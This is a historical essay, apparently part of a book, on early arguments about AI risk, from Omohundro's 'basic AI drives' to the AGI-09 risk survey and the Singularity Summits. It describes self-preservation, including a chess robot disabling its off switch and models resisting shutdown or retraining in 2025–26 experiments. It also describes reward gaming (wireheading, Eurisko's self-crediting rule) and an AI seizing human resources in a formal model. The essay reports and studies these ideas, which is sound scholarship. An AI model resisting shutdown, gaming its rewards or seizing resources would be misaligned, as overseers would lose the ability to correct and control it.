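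Inconsistent beliefs can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever the weather.

Competitors and predators push people and animals to get rid of such weaknesses, but only the ones that somebody is currently exploiting. At the Summit, Omohundro described a bird that took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, because evolution had not prepared it for shiny bumpers. A self-improving AI, he argued, would look for every possible weakness in advance and remove each one unless doing so took too many resources. It would eventually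 become the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, a model he thought would describe future machines well even though it describes people poorly.

### Guarding the goal

A machine with a utility function has a strong reason to protect that function. A robot that values chess can predict that it will play less chess if somebody changes its goal to checkers. That outcome is bad by its present standards, so it should resist the change. This is awkward for engineers, who normally expect to correct their mistakes after testing a product.

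Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. One is a function that refers to itself. If a system's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function equals zero, it does best by overwriting the function. He thought nobody was likely to want such a machine. Another exception arises when the function takes up a lot of storage, because the system might then delete parts it never expects to use.

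He found the remaining exception more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman, whose comments had also led him to make additions to the paper. In a conflict, an agent may do better if it adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and shows its opponent that it has done so. An agent that only cared about its original goal might not bother with revenge once the damage was done, because revenge uses resources. An agent that values revenge will carry out the threat, which gives the opponent a reason not to attack. The exception matters more than its brief mention in the talk suggests, since powerful AIs might well have to deal with rivals. Haggstrom (2020) announced a paper with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how such game-theoretic considerations complicate the theory. Its title refers to "An AGI modifying its utility function".

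A machine might also cheat by altering its own measure of success. Omohundro compared this to experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and ignored food and sex. A chess robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in some register. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro said the problem does not arise if the goal is to win actual games. This solution is harder than it sounds, because a machine knows about actual games only through its sensors and records.

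Something similar had already happened in a real program. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, quotes Douglas Lenat's 1983 account of Eurisko, which invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. Lenat's team found that one rule had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture. They solved the problem by adding a small piece of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This protection worked, but Eurisko was far less capable than the machines that Omohundro expected to get around such barriers.

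### The off switch and the need for more

The best-known step in the argument deals with shutdown. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games of chess as possible. Suppose it wins six games a day and could run for another 1,000 days, winning 6,000 games, but its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If the robot plays as usual, it can expect six more wins. If it gives up today's games to try to disable the switch, with only a 1% chance of success, it can expect 0.01 × 6,000 = 60 wins. Trying is the better choice at any chance above one in a thousand. Although nobody programmed the robot to fear death, its utility function favors staying on because it can't win games while it is off.

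The result depends on how the owner wrote the goal. If the goal counted only today's games, trying to disable the switch would score zero and playing on would score six. The owner could award points for a shutdown, but the amount would be hard to set. At 7,000 points, the robot would score highest by provoking its owner into switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) made the broader point that simple proposals tend to create complex incentives, which lead to the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He added that he had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard.

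The last drive Omohundro described was to acquire resources. He argued that space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, so almost any system will try to get more of them. Unless its utility function includes other people, it has no built-in reason to avoid hurting them in the process. A chess robot could use extra computers to play better and extra copies of itself to play more, so he predicted that it would try to break into other machines.

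Stealing resources is a separate step from wanting them, because a machine could also buy them or work for them. Whether it would steal depends on how the drawbacks of each option compare, a point critics soon took up.

### How people responded

Omohundro's transcript includes no questions or discussion, so it doesn't show whether the workshop agreed with him. Shulman's comments show that at least one person at the meeting had studied the paper closely. In 2016, Omohundro wrote that videos of some of his older lectures showed people standing up, red in the face, and shouting things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that the logic applied only to evolved creatures. He did not say which lectures he meant, so his recollection can't be taken as a record of the Memphis talk.

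The AGI-08 website lists a New Scientist article by Celeste Biever and a front-page story in The Daily News, a Memphis newspaper, as coverage of the conference. The listing is not evidence that either journalist wrote about the drives. The argument had received clearer press coverage six months earlier, when Bailey summarised it in Reason.

Omohundro spent much of his San Francisco talk on the consequences of the drives, good and bad, and finished with the American constitution and Bhutan's measure of Gross National Happiness. In Memphis he concentrated on the reasoning, added the exceptions and the cheating problem, and dropped creativity from the list of drives. This suited an audience of AI researchers, who could judge the reasoning, but he had little time to defend it in ten minutes.

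### "Could" and "would"

Omohundro wrote in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that these drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", but he defined them more cautiously, as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If the chess robot's utility function took away 10,000 points for resisting a shutdown, trying to disable the switch would lose the robot more than it gained, even though the robot would still benefit from staying on. A tendency may therefore never show up in behaviour. Omohundro could accept this, since his practical conclusion was that engineers need to design goals carefully, and somebody would still have to define "resisting" well enough that the robot could not get round it. But showing that a system will tend to act in a certain way does not establish that it will.

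In the most careful assessment of the argument, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly separated a weak claim, that AI systems could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that they very likely would. They judged the weak claim "nearly certainly true", because every step makes the machine better at achieving its original goal and none requires a malfunction. They said the strong claim needed extra assumptions, for which "The Basic AI Drives" had given no real evidence.

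Armstrong and colleagues used humans as a test case. Humans are intelligent and have goals, but they do not maximise expected utility, many reject high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational. Omohundro had cited the self-improvement industry as evidence for his argument. They replied that all the people who do not want to improve themselves should then count as evidence against it. The strong claim therefore requires assuming either that advanced AIs would have different motivations from a large part of humanity, or that people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Both assumptions are possible, but the theorem does not imply them.

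They mainly doubted whether a machine would choose to become a maximiser at all. The theorem shows that an agent which is not a maximiser can be exploited in principle, but not that anyone will exploit it often enough to matter. People fall for extended warranties, yet they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly, and a machine with similar common sense would have little reason to change. Exact maximisation is also impossible in practice, because no real system can calculate the consequences of every action. Becoming a maximiser is risky too, because a maximiser sacrifices everything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. A machine that did not fully understand its own values might therefore reasonably refuse to fix them permanently in a utility function. Groups of agents might even agree to stay less than fully rational in order to get along.

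Another difficulty with the theorem is that any series of choices maximises some utility function, if the function is allowed to be strange enough. The traveller who spent $450 circling between Memphis, Chicago and New York could be someone who values air miles. So knowing that an AI maximises utility is not enough to predict that it will grab resources. One also needs to know something about what it values. Armstrong and colleagues thought that general predictions might still hold if machines had much simpler goals than people do, which they considered a fairly reasonable assumption.

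More recent versions of the argument depend on competence. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales states it roughly as follows: being exploitable plausibly interferes with competence, sophisticated systems are likely to act competently, and so they are likely to maximise expected utility. The argument's strength then depends largely on how much a little exploitability reduces competence. Human experience suggests that a person can be very competent and still inconsistent.

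Armstrong and colleagues were sympathetic critics. They thanked the Singularity Institute for its support and noted that people who proposed easy ways out of the danger had so far always overlooked something. They also suggested that Omohundro's work would be better used as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. A designer could then explain how a particular AI would differ from the model and whether the difference made it safer. Although this reading is much less alarming than the example of a chess robot that behaves like a sociopath, it seems the fairest reading of the argument.

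### Waser's reply

Mark Waser published a reply, *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), and presented it at an AAAI symposium in Arlington, Virginia, that November. He agreed that intelligent machines would be dangerous without precautions, but argued that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a state towards which systems drift from many starting points.

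Waser started from Omohundro's premise that resources help with almost any goal, and argued that allies and trading partners do too. He later summarised the argument with an image from horror films, saying that an intelligence that never asks for help and ignores everyone else's interests will do well only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He thought any machine with enough foresight would know this. He cited humanity as proof that intelligent, goal-seeking beings can live together.

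Goertzel discussed the idea on his blog that same month. The Multiverse According to Ben (2008) says that societies without some form of cooperative ethics are unlikely to survive unless they adopt one. This claim about societies could be true without protecting anybody from one exceptionally powerful individual. Joshua Fox and Shulman made this objection in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI were so powerful that people could not threaten it.

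Waser answered that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability would eventually be the better strategy even for an AI nobody could threaten. But he conceded that a poorly designed machine "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He also said that people's moral sense restrains them more than their reason does, which weakens his original claim that foresight would be enough. He took the dispute to the 2011 AGI conference, and by 2014 he wanted engineers to build in moral emotions that a machine could not remove. He still disagreed with Omohundro about where intelligence leads in the long run, but both now thought that safety depended on the design.

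### A formal model

The argument was mostly in words for eight years, until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave part of it a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both were affiliated with MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, which also supported the work.

Their model divides the universe into *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every step an agent acts in each region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available. Actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final states of the regions:

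U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. Suppose people live in region *h*, and the agent is indifferent to that region, meaning that *U*ₕ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan still takes resources from *h* if the agent can extract them without a lasting loss and then use them to do better elsewhere than it could have done without them. This contradicts many people's intuition that the agent would leave *h* alone.

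They extended the result to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose it can achieve at most 100 elsewhere without these resources and 130 with them. If it could lose at most 20 by ruining region *h*, it will still take the resources, because it gains 30. If it could lose 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this. A small amount of concern for people may therefore not be enough to stop the agent.

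They also worked through a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many of them as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip one. As long as there is enough left to fix in the other regions, an agent that does not care about region *h* burns all the bits there, or all but one. An agent that does care about *h* turns some bits there into 1s and burns others, leaving at most one 0. Either way, if the inhabitants preferred some other pattern of 0s and 1s, they lose it.

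Under this model, a powerful agent will trade with people for as long as trade brings in more than taking things by force. Waser was right, on this account, so long as the machine was not much stronger than humanity as a whole. Beyond that point, it would have no incentive to cooperate unless it valued people for their own sake. The model also applies to the suggestion that an AI would go off and use the plentiful resources of space. The AI would still have reason to take the Earth's resources as well if they were worth more to it than what it would use up in taking them.

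The theorems do not settle whether real machines would become utility maximisers, which Armstrong and colleagues had questioned two years earlier, because the agent in the model is a maximiser by definition. The agent also finds the best plan without any limit on its reasoning, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares said that their model was not suited to working out when a limited agent would start to behave this way. They acknowledged that it handles self-preservation only crudely, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. The model therefore gives its strongest support to the drive towards resources. They wrote that anyone who already found Omohundro's reasoning obvious would find the theorems trivial. Omohundro called the work "a great start".

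### Evidence from AI models

Omohundro had no advanced systems to test in 2008, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 did. In staged experiments, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down before they had finished a task, and some acted to keep further training from changing their goals. How often this happened varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions, and many models complied. Nobody had given these systems an explicit utility function. They had learned from human writing, which is full of characters who want to survive, and training had rewarded them for completing tasks. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that resisted had reasoned its way to self-protection, as Omohundro's chess robot would, or had picked up the habit in some other way. The experiments do support the weaker claim that such behaviour can appear without anyone intending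 it.

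## Arlington, March 2009: what AGI researchers said about the danger

At the second AGI conference, a year after the Memphis meeting, three researchers asked 21 attendees how likely human-level AI was to turn out badly for humanity. The Memphis meeting had produced no count of how many AGI researchers shared Omohundro's worry.

AGI-09 ran from 6 to 9 March 2009 at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. Its *Preliminary Call for Papers* capped attendance at 150. *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) put the turnout at about 100, fewer than the Memphis organisers had counted. Most attendees were academics, but Google, GE and AT&T also sent people, and a sizeable group came from start-ups.

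### The survey

Ben Goertzel, who chaired the conference, ran the survey with Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, and Ted Goertzel, a sociologist. Their 2010 paper, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, calls the participants "leading specialists" but does not explain how they were chosen. Eleven came from universities, including six doctoral students. Six led research at information-technology or independent AI organisations, and two worked for large corporations. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

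*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, credits the method to earlier surveys of expert judgment, in particular one of climate scientists about the effect of aerosols. All participants answered the same questions and then received individual follow-ups. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%.

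The median estimates for when AI would pass the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI. When participants asked for clarification, the researchers running the survey told them to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. If the median estimates were right, there was a 10% chance that people had at most 11 years to make such a system safe.

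Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the others. Some expected AI to do Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because a machine pretending to be a person must fake boredom and irrationality.

When participants imagined $100 billion a year for AGI research, their predicted dates moved by only a few years, although some of them read $1 billion because of a typo. Several thought that so much funding would slow the work by turning researchers into fund-raisers and administrators, much as Yudkowsky had feared for Friendly AI.

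### How likely was a bad outcome?

The researchers asked about danger only in connection with the Turing test. Participants estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity outcome" in three scenarios, in which the first AGI able to pass the test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a for-profit company.

Four participants put the risk above 60% for all three developers. The others differed so widely that Goertzel and colleagues reported no typical answer. Only four people gave the same figure for each developer. The rest thought the risk depended on who built AGI first, but they disagreed about which developer was most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about what its owners might do with it.

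This split is relevant to the Singularity Institute's case, but it does not cleanly separate participants who accepted that case from those who feared misuse. Yudkowsky had argued that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals would be dangerous whoever built it, and someone who fully accepted this might well give three similar figures. Someone who feared misuse would care a great deal whether the owner was an army. But a participant could fear an accident and still expect one developer to be more careful than another, and someone who gave three identical figures could have thought the risk was low in every case.

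The wording also makes the high figures hard to interpret. AI Impacts describes the question as about a *strongly* negative outcome, but the caption in the journal article omits "strongly". One participant predicted that AGI would eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. Someone who considered mass unemployment negative for humanity could answer 60% without expecting anybody to die, so the figures can't be read as estimates of the chance of extinction.

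Using the Turing test in the question is also a problem, because participants who expected machines to do Nobel-quality science first might have thought the dangerous moment would come before a machine passed the test.

### What 21 answers can show

Four people out of 21 is 19%. Even if the 21 had been a random sample from a large population of AGI researchers, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 8% to 40%.

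The respondents were also not a random sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts points out that people who go to an AGI conference probably expect human-level AI unusually soon. A 2006 poll of academics who mostly did not work on AGI suggests how large the difference could be. It was taken at AI@50, a meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary, and asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In response, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Goertzel and colleagues cite the poll and write that their results broadly agree with it. That is hard to accept, even allowing for the different question, because the median participant in Arlington gave even odds that AI would pass the Turing test within 31 years.

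It is less clear which way selection skewed the answers about danger. Someone convinced that AGI will ruin the world may avoid a field that is trying to build it, but a researcher who finds the question urgent has more reason to go to Arlington than one who never thinks about it.

Ben Goertzel's double role is another reason for caution. He wanted people to take AGI seriously, and the magazine article ends with the claim that human-level AI in the near future is no longer a fringe belief. Participants may also have hesitated to tell the chairman of an AGI conference that AGI would be a disaster, which if anything makes the four high answers more credible. To their credit, the researchers published those answers and the doubts about funding, although neither would help anyone raise money for AGI.

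The survey therefore doesn't show what AGI researchers in general believed, but it does show that some people close to the field thought a bad outcome more likely than not. The magazine article does not match answers to occupations, so the four may include people who were not AI researchers. Even so, their answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that only outsiders worried about AGI.

### Later surveys

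AGI researchers later answered a two-question poll at the 2011 conference in Mountain View and another poll at Oxford in December 2012. In the Oxford poll, the median date for even odds of human-level AI was again 2040, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. The closest large comparison on the danger is an October 2023 survey of AI researchers of all kinds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, reports its results, from 2,778 people who had written for six leading AI conferences and journals.

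Participants had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then say how good or bad the long-run effect would be. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. The mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave at least 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Arlington, because "extremely bad" is a much stricter test than "negative-to-humanity". Still, by 2023 a researcher could meet colleagues who took the possibility seriously without attending an AGI conference.

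The sample was also much better. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, paid those who took part, and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Worried people might still have been more willing to answer, but the median probability given for extinction or a similar catastrophe was also 5% among participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The Arlington researchers could not make this check because everyone they asked had already thought a good deal about AGI.

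Grace and colleagues also asked about the intelligence explosion, which the Arlington researchers had addressed only in their dates for superhuman AI. Grace's team described an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median participant thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct, but saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level.

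A newer and larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. It analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe, because they think it treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain they are.

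The two results are compatible. A person can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about existing problems such as fraud or fake news. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, and some of those may be about extinction too. Only about 4% of the people they invited gave usable responses (4,260 in all), so their results are more open to bias than those of Grace and colleagues.

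Opinion may have shifted since then. In 2023, 35% of participants said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In a new survey reported in November, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions were different, so the size of any change is uncertain.

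Experts still disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize problems, which are seven famous math problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

### The workshop on the future of AI

As in Memphis, the organisers held a workshop on the wider consequences of AGI after the main conference. They announced that it would grow to a full day, Monday 9 March, and the conference fee covered it. In their call for papers, they asked whether robots smarter than people could seize power and dominate society. If engineers could make AI morally better than humans, they asked next, wouldn't people have a duty to obey it? They also complained that films such as *Terminator* had given the public a skewed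 view, and asked how to encourage a balanced one.

AGI-09's *The Future of AI* includes both the announcement and a later list of sessions with links to recordings. They differ considerably.

| Session | Announced by name | In the later list |
|---|---|---|
| Selmer Bringsjord, "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" | Yes | 50 minutes |
| Ben Goertzel, "Is Sousveillance the Best Path to Ethical AGI?" | Yes | 30 minutes |
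| Mark Waser, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines" | No | 30 minutes |
| Robin Hanson, "The Economics of AI" | Yes | Absent |
| James Albus, on how people will get income if AGI does all the jobs | Yes | Absent |
| Debate between Hugo de Garis and J. Storrs Hall, "Artilect War or Utopia?" | Yes | Absent |
| Panel on hard takeoff | Yes | Absent |
| Itamar Arel, "Working Toward Pragmatic Convergence in AGI" | No | 20 minutes |
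| Thomas McCabe, "Failure and Successes in AGI Projects" | No | 20 minutes |
| Panel on a roadmap for AGI | No | 50 minutes |

The later list runs from 2 to 6 p.m., which suggests that the full day was cut to an afternoon, though the missing items may have been held in a morning session that nobody recorded. Of the 200 minutes listed for talks and discussion, 90 were for the progress and prospects of AGI research itself.

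The three talks on ethics took different approaches to safety. Bringsjord's title warns against relying on rules to restrain a machine that has no ethics. Goertzel asked whether mutual "sousveillance" might be the best route to ethical AGI. The word means watching from below, as when citizens film the police. Such a system might catch a group building something dangerous in secret, but it would help less when well-meaning builders made a mistake, which was the case Yudkowsky worried about most. Waser, who had argued the previous November that intelligent machines would tend towards ethics, spoke about ethics for machines that rewrite themselves.

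The debate would have continued an argument from Memphis, where both men had spoken. De Garis's "artilect war" is a future war between people who want to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. The hard-takeoff panel is the more serious gap, because a public discussion among specialists would have been useful evidence of how they saw their main dispute with the Institute.

Safety was no closer to the main programme than it had been in 2008, and in print it was further away. The Memphis workshop papers had appeared in the same volume as the technical work. For Arlington, the final versions of main conference papers were due on 1 January, while AGI-09's *Call For Papers* set a workshop deadline of 20 January, which the organisers later extended to 15 February. They promised workshop authors an online proceedings, with the possibility of a journal article or a later book.

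*Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter, 2009) contains 33 full papers and 13 position papers. Arkin's Memphis talk on military robots had been in the main session on system architecture (AGI-08). Arkin had a design to present, while warnings without one still went to the workshop. The survey appeared in 2011 in *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, a journal that people building AGI had little professional reason to read.

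## New York, October 2009: the Summit as a paid event, to its end in 2012

The fourth Singularity Summit took place at the 92nd Street Y in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009, seven months after the AGI researchers had met in Arlington. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, put the audience at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498. Admission had been free in 2006 and $50 in 2007, when Emerson remarked that an event of this kind would normally cost hundreds of dollars.

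The organisers had also changed how they described themselves. In 2007 they chose the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" and called the Institute a non-profit "for the study of safe advanced AI". In its press release for the New York Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) said it was "devoted to studying the benefits and risks of advanced technologies", a broader description that didn't mention AI. The release also quoted Kurzweil, who called the Summit the premier conference on the singularity and said each year's was better than the last.

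### Two days at the 92nd Street Y

The programme was as broad as the new description. Speakers discussed driverless cars, quantum computing, consciousness, ageing, forecasting and copying human brains into software. The general AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave talks, as did the philosopher David Chalmers.

Myers reported that Brad Templeton was one of the crowd's favourites. Templeton showed videos of robotic cars and promised that "robots won't drink and drive". Human drivers were killing about 40,000 people a year in the United States. An insurance agent in the audience asked what would happen to collision insurance if nobody had accidents. The audience applauded wildly when Kurzweil came on stage.

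Peter Thiel connected the singularity with the financial crisis. He argued that a loan is a claim on the future, because the bank expects the borrower to grow richer and pay it back. A severe credit crisis, in his view, therefore meant that people had been wrong about future growth. Since he thought growth depended on new technology, he called the recession a technology crisis. He told the audience that the singularity was the most important economic, political and technological question they had to answer, but he treated slow progress as the main danger.

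The Institute's own people gave most of the talks on risk. The organisers gave the subject a prominent place by opening with "Shaping the intelligence explosion", a talk by Anna Salamon, a member of the Institute's staff. Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive biases and giant risks". Goertzel's talk was called "Pathways to Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence", but its subtitle mentioned virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists, which suggests that he spent much of it on systems to build.

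A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, wrote posts from the hall on both days. He was already a sceptic, having published an essay called "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers". In his first post, he called Salamon's speech a fairly standard one about "promise and peril", with much more promise than peril. The peril, as he heard it, amounted to "what if we all kill ourselves?" He admitted that this was an important question but wrote nothing more about the talk.

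Michael Vassar, by then the Institute's president, was blunter with the press. He told Myers that people living after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today.

### The panel on changing the world

The second-to-last item on the programme was a panel called "Changing the world", with Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who campaigns for research to stop ageing. Vassar moderated, and asked the panellists when they had realised that they wanted to change the world.

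De Grey had wanted to be a great pianist until he realized the world already had plenty. Later he was horrified to find nobody working on stopping ageing. Thiel had planned to be an entrepreneur, but once he learned about the singularity, it seemed natural to join in and save the world. Yudkowsky shrugged, threw up his arms and said that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world".

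According to The New Atlantis, this got only scattered laughter and applause. "The audience seems uncomfortable with him," its blogger wrote of Yudkowsky, adding, "I am, anyway." The blogger thought Yudkowsky sounded condescending and kept attacking straw men, even though the audience was overwhelmingly on his side. He found Thiel the most charming.

This is one critic's impression of the mood, and he was open about his own dislike. Thin applause for a joke does not show that 800 people doubted the argument. But the Institute depended on Yudkowsky to recruit researchers and donors, so it mattered if he put off even some of the people who had paid to hear him.

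The panellists disagreed about how to persuade people. De Grey favoured embarrassing opponents until they saw how wrong they were about ageing. Thiel did not think this worked, because people have very different values and may have deep reasons for their beliefs. He preferred to explain himself carefully. When Vassar asked what they would do if they were not working on the singularity, Yudkowsky chose studying human rationality, Thiel chose competition and the way it can crush people, and de Grey chose existential risks "besides aging". De Grey was using "existential risks" more loosely than Bostrom, who had excluded ageing from them at the first Summit.

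### How many talks were about danger

MIRI still publishes a list of the talks from all seven Summits, so a rough count is possible. The table covers individual talks and leaves out introductions, follow-ups, panels, debates, interviews, question sessions and a 2012 group session for young people Thiel was funding.

A talk counts as being about danger if its title is about a threat from advanced AI or how its arrival could go well for people. This rule is generous enough to include Goertzel's "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity" and Yudkowsky's 2009 talk, although the latter's title does not mention AI. Yudkowsky's 2006 talk and the 2007 talks by Omohundro and James Hughes have less revealing titles, but they also count because people who heard or published them described their contents. The next column covers ageing and medicine, the human brain and mind, and the pace of technology in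 general. Talks on how to build AI are under "other", along with economics, robots and everything else.

| Year | City | Talks | Danger from AI | Longevity, brain or general progress | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 2008 | San Jose | 13 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2009 | New York | 26 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 20 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
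| 2011 | New York | 23 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 2012 | San Francisco | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

A third of the talks at the first two Summits were about danger (10 of 30), compared with about one in fourteen at the next five (7 of 96). Part of the drop may be due to better records of the early meetings, but even without the three early talks counted for their content rather than their titles, the early figure is 7 of 30, or nearly a quarter. No title from 2008 met the test, although Marshall Brain spoke that year about robots and unemployment.

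The list omits at least one talk, Ned Seeman's on DNA, which The New Atlantis describes. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which stops at 2011, differs in a few entries but gives the same numbers for danger. Titles can also hide a talk's relevance. Chalmers's 2009 talk, "Simulation and the singularity", is under "other", yet the Institute later named him as a speaker who went on to do important work relevant to its mission.

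The 2007 programme had given the subject more room. Bailey reported that Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine that the ancient Greeks had built AI and given it their values. Such machines would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights, he argued, so copying today's values into a machine and locking them there cannot be enough. J. Storrs Hall made a similar point by trying to apply the laws of Hammurabi, which deal with fraud by herdsmen, to the collapse of Enron. He wanted machines to have something like a conscience, which can adapt old rules to new cases.

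Hughes pointed to the Storm worm, malicious software that had infected over 50 million computers and attacked anyone who tried to stop it, as a small example of what a rogue AI might do online. He suggested that governments might have to control dangerous AI as they control nuclear weapons. Bailey, a journalist, objected in print that governments can behave like psychopaths too, and that no ban would stop determined people from building AI in secret. Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation worried more generally that technology creates power faster than cultures learn to use it well. Bailey disagreed with him as well, arguing that people had become richer, freer and less violent.

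Later there was much less of this. The Institute had built a large event, but hardly anyone from outside used it to make the Institute's case. Of the seven talks on danger after 2007, people with positions at the Institute gave five (Yudkowsky two, and Salamon, Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser one each). The roboticist David Hanson and the novelist David Brin gave the other two. Hanson argued in 2010 that characters were the key to friendly AI, and Brin asked in the title of his 2011 talk why wanting to make gods would bother anybody.

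The need to sell tickets probably contributed to this. Someone who pays $498 expects famous speakers and a varied weekend, and few famous people in 2009 wanted to talk about the dangers of superhuman AI.

### Who came

Nobody seems to have published a survey of the audience, so the evidence is mostly anecdotes and round numbers. *Calling all transhumanists*, a preview of the New York meeting, said that the 2008 Summit had drawn 1,000 "curious academics and entrepreneurs". *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the Institute's tax returns posted on the discussion site LessWrong, says that the 2009 Summit was larger than the one in 2008, and that 2010 was supposedly the largest up to then. The preview's figure for 2008 and the analysis's claim about 2009 can both be true only if well over 800 people came to New York, and since previews tend to repeat organisers' figures, the 1,000 is the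 less reliable. In August 2011, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed about 1,000 people a year. A range of 600 to 1,000 for each paid Summit fits nearly all of these reports.

The Summits had begun to attract people with money. In New York, Myers met two hedge-fund managers who had flown in from London for the weekend because they thought the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. The New Atlantis's blogger felt overdressed among the computer scientists and had lunch with a British cabin maker from Long Island. According to a press report excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012*, attendees at the last Summit, in 2012, included engineers from Google and IBM, hedge-fund analysts and defence contractors who built AI.

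Academic computer scientists who did not already care about the subject were harder to reach. Myers quoted Ariel Rabkin, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended. He said that AI comparable to a human was really hard and nowhere close, and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. "We don't think about it," he told her. Rabkin was one student, but his department was one of the world's leading ones, and Berkeley was about an hour from the halls where the Institute had held its first three Summits.

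Recordings reached more people than the meetings did. The LessWrong analysis mentions hundreds of thousands of online viewers but does not specify whether these were separate people or how long they watched. Many of the talks survive in a form that anyone can search because volunteers transcribed them.

### What the press wrote

The Summits won a lot of press coverage for an event run by such a small organisation. In its strategic plan, the Institute listed coverage in TIME, NPR, Scientific American, Forbes, Wired and The New York Times. The science writer Carl Zimmer used the 2009 meeting for an article on the future of the mind, which appeared in Playboy (Zimmer 2010) and also in Scientific American. In it, he assured readers that Chalmers, one of the speakers, was not insane. Zimmer returned in 2012 to give a talk called "Our Viral Future".

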